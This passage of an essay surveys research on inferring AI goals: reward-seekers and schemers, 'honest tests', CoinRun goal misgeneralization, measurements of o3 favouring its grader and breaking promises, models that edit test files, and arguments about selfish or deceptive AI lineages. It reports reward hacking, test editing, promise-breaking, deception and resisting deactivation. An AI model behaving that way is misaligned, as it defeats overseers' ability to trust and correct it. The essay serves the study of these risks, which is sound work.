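Human desires are mostly a kludge in this sense. A man who organised his life around having as many descendants as possible would be a fitness-seeker, and a man who had children only so that someone would take over the farm would be closer to a schemer.

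Suppose also that each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by the proportion of tasks on which it earns the reward. After 50 rounds, the pattern that tries to do what the user asked will have 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent, of its original influence. The other three will have lost none, and engineers can't tell from the training record which of them is steering the program. Correcting the tests would preserve the pattern the engineers wanted, but they still couldn't tell from the record which of the four was steering the program. They could also use "inoculation prompting", which means telling the program during training that it may exploit faulty tests. A program that tries to follow instructions can then earn the full reward without disobeying anyone.

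When several motives earn the same reward, the reward alone doesn't determine which one develops. Mallen thinks simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single goal applies to every task and training can reinforce it every time. But a schemer also has to keep working out that earning the reward serves its plans. Since this is always true during training, the extra reasoning is redundant and might disappear. These arguments are reasonable but speculative. A kludge also has an advantage, because proxies save computation, just as disliking pain saves a child from having to work out what is harmful.

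### Fitness-seekers and honest tests

A program could want any of several things that lie close to selection in the causal graph. Mallen separates them in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026). A reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A return-seeker cares only about the return on its present action, which many training methods use to decide how strongly to reinforce that action:

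G_t = r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action has a return equal to that reward, so a return-seeker behaves like a reward-seeker. An influence-seeker wants to be the pattern in control after release, even if that means giving up some reward.

Mallen suggests that an "honest test" could expose some of these motives. Experimenters put the program on an isolated computer and truthfully offer it control of its own training, including the power to set its reward to the maximum. They don't hide that they are watching, or that they may not release a program that accepts the offer.

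| What the program wants | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward now | Accepts | The reward matters more to it than its later removal |
| Influence after release | Refuses | Accepting could prevent its release |
| Long-term power | Refuses | Accepting could prevent its release |
| What its developers want | Refuses | The developers would not want it to accept |

Accepting the offer is therefore strong evidence of a motive the developers didn't intend. Refusing is much weaker evidence that the program lacks such a motive, because a reward-seeker may also refuse if it doubts the offer and expects the experimenters to step in and retrain it.

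The test becomes less useful if developers train against it. If a company discards or retrains every program that accepts, it selects for refusal, and influence-seekers and schemers will refuse just as well-meaning programs do. Mallen thinks a company racing its competitors would find this hard to resist, since it would otherwise have to release a program with visible faults or fall behind.

Mallen says these types are idealised and expects real programs to have mixed motives. We also don't know how close training comes to finding the patterns that would do best, and Birch raised much the same doubt about Grafen's proofs. But Mallen thinks the model's most important gap is that it neglects reflection. A person who inherits a mix of desires can think about them and decide at twenty never to have children. A program that can reason about its own motives might revise them too. Mallen suspects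 that even a weak long-term goal could prevail over a strong desire for immediate reward, because a program that cares only about the present has little reason to preserve its motives. People also get many of their desires from culture, and programs that share memories or talk to one another might similarly acquire motives after training.

### Moving the coin

Several motives can produce the same behavior in training, so experimenters have to create situations in which those motives lead to different actions. An early example used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, with a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always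 at the far right, next to a wall.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged monsters skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The agent had been selected for getting the coin, but that was not its behavioural goal.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. Like Perdeck's young starlings, it was keeping to a direction rather than heading for a place. But another part of the program, which estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the wall. Whether a coin was in view made no noticeable difference to these estimates. One part of the program was therefore tracking a direction and the other a place, so looking for a single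 goal behind both would be misleading.

Counting coins would not have revealed the agent's goal. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training did not go after the moved coin but still got it in 59.13 per cent of levels. That figure alone might suggest that the agent was partly seeking coins, but a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels, and the trained agent's small advantage may have come from being better at staying alive.

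Fairly small changes in training greatly changed the agent's behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became much more likely to head for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also built a maze with keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and got a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed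 the keys it was carrying. It had learned to pursue keys, a proxy that came up more often than the reward, much as people pursue sweetness.

### Changing what a language model believes

A language model is harder to test because it may detect that it is being tested. If experimenters tell it that the program grading its work rewards one thing and the user wants another, it may choose whichever answer seems likely to look good. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 treated such a contrast as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred.

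The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed before testing them. They used a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI systems behaved, so the copies could not just imitate an example.

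It was important to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in earlier trials where the documents described only one party, models drew conclusions about the others. For example, one model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

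To measure how far a model sides with the grader, Højmark and colleagues compare how often the two copies use a given style:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the other party does)

The logit of a rate p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). Using logits keeps the measure from levelling off when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than the other party.

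They checked the method on three models, trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model had learned to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly over users. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome an existing lean towards the grader. That is plausible, but the result also shows that a single measurement can mislead.

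Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at four stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less.

They also tested whether the model would break a promise, a more serious matter than quotation marks. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the job. One set of documents claimed that the grader wanted the task done at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other set claimed the reverse. The early copy broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task done, and 24 per cent if it believed the grader wanted honesty.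 For the late copy, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. In logits, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2.

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, just as the CoinRun agent's success depended on where the coin was. A developer who saw only that the copy kept its promise 91 per cent of the time might have concluded that it valued honesty.

Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the tendency to favour the grader. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one question of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The false documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how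 to edit them.

These results come mostly from short tasks and, for o3, from a single training run. Training a model on false documents might also change more than the intended beliefs. And researchers can't use the method to distinguish fitness-seekers, which pursue the grader's approval for its own sake, from schemers, which pursue it as a means to something else.

Researchers can also look for evidence inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations of graders. When Anthropic's researchers counteracted these representations, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So the model had an internal state that represented the grader and influenced its actions, which is part of what a represented goal requires. But this doesn't show that the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake.

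Other researchers ask how strongly a model pursues a goal it has been given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has, and uses smaller tasks to estimate those abilities. Suppose a model estimates a length accurately by averaging ten measurements when that is the whole task. If it takes only two measurements when the length is one step in a larger project, its poor result shows a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's behaviour in altered surroundings and also searches for the goal in its internal representations. A modeller needs both kinds of evidence to claim that a program represents a goal, because a habit can also look persistent from outside.

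### Programs that compete for copies

Training adjusts the weights of one network. Companies and users then decide which finished programs to copy, imitate or abandon. This second process is closer to natural selection than training is, because different programs compete. It also uses a different criterion, so a program that earned high rewards in training may still disappear if nobody wants to use it.

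Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that this competition will tend to produce selfish AI systems. He relied on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds leave more successors than others. AI systems meet all three. Suppose one company's AI never breaks the law, while a rival's merely avoids getting caught. The rival's AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects systems that deceive people, gain power and resist deactivation to spread for similar reasons. "Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense. Such behaviour requires no selfish intention, so selfishness in this sense is at most an as-if goal.

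The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, and breeders have made many of them gentle and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or not letting them breed. Whether selection favors selfishness depends on who controls reproduction, because a domestic animal's traits spread if its owners like them, rather than if they help it survive and breed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated, since people decide which ones to develop and release.

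They add that competition between companies doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Aviation became much safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash and governments enforce safety rules. They also think it matters little that engineers don't fully understand how neural networks work. Farmers bred plants for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although their experiments sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

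Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human control. They disagree with him about whether competition under human control would have the same result.

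Boudry and Friederich's argument is weaker on deception, because breeders can select only for what they notice. They reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so selection can't have produced the selfishness by rewarding the hiding. But a program could deceive people without caring about its own survival. The late copy of o3 broke its promises when it believed that the grader wanted the task done. If developers kept the programs that scored best with such a grader, they would unintentionally select for breaking promises.

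### AI systems that design their successors

Breeders also have less control when the animals design their own young. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AI systems propose new programs and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. Mutations in DNA are usually small, and later mutations can undo them. An AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself, and its line might never return to an earlier design. Harris therefore pictures the possible programs as a tree that keeps branching:

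y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_m(t) is the quantity of program m at step t, and f_m is its fitness, which people control. Q_nm is the probability that m designs program n as its successor, and this probability depends on how m works. The equation adds up the contributions of all the programs that might design n.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If every program designs a single successor slightly worse than itself, fitness falls at every step, because people have nothing better to choose. The fittest program does not necessarily win either, because the ability to design good successors matters more in the long run than a program's own fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If they start in equal quantities, after ten steps A's line will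 have grown threefold and B's 512-fold, so B's line will make up more than 99 per cent of the total. Harris calls a line's long-run growth factor per step its "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest level that any program in the tree can reach, provided that fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and designs only further copies of itself, so worse successors can't make a good design disappear.

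This is good news only if people give computing power to the right programs. Harris considers a case in which real ability and deceiving the people who judge the program each add to a program's fitness. If programs inherit the two independently and the other conditions hold, selection will push both to their maximum. Suppose ability contributes 10 and successful deception adds 3. If we start with equal quantities of locked honest programs and locked deceptive ones, the deceptive ones will make up about 93 per cent of the total after ten steps. People control the computing power throughout, so these programs are still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition.

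Harris suggests judging programs by their performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human opinion. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, but programs could still exploit mistakes in the tasks, as the coding program did with its faulty tests. The model is also greatly simplified, with programs that don't communicate, combine their designs or change their strategy in response to what people do. Harris deliberately attributes no intentions to them and treats their successors as a mechanical result of their code. Deception could therefore spread through the whole population without any program having the goal of being copied.

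### What a modeller has to state

A modeller who names a program's goal should first say whether the goal belongs to one network, one part of a network or a whole line of successive programs. The goal may differ between them, as the two parts of the CoinRun program show. The modeller should also say whether "goal" means a selection criterion, a behavioural goal, a represented goal or just a useful description.

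To infer a program's goal from how it came about, the modeller has to describe the criterion that people or software actually applied, including any tests before release, and not just what the designers hoped for. The modeller then has to list other goals that would have met this criterion equally well and find a situation in which they would lead to different actions. If nobody has observed the program in such a situation, the modeller can list possible goals but has no good reason to pick one.

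A claim about a program's goal should also be limited to the conditions that were tested. After training with the coin always at the far right, the part of the CoinRun agent that chose its movements kept moving it right when the coin was elsewhere, so it is wrong to say that "the agent wants coins". For the late copy of o3, a careful statement would be that, before any safety training and on the tasks the researchers tried, its choices depended strongly on what it believed the grader would reward. Why they depended on the grader is still unknown, and further training could change the answer.
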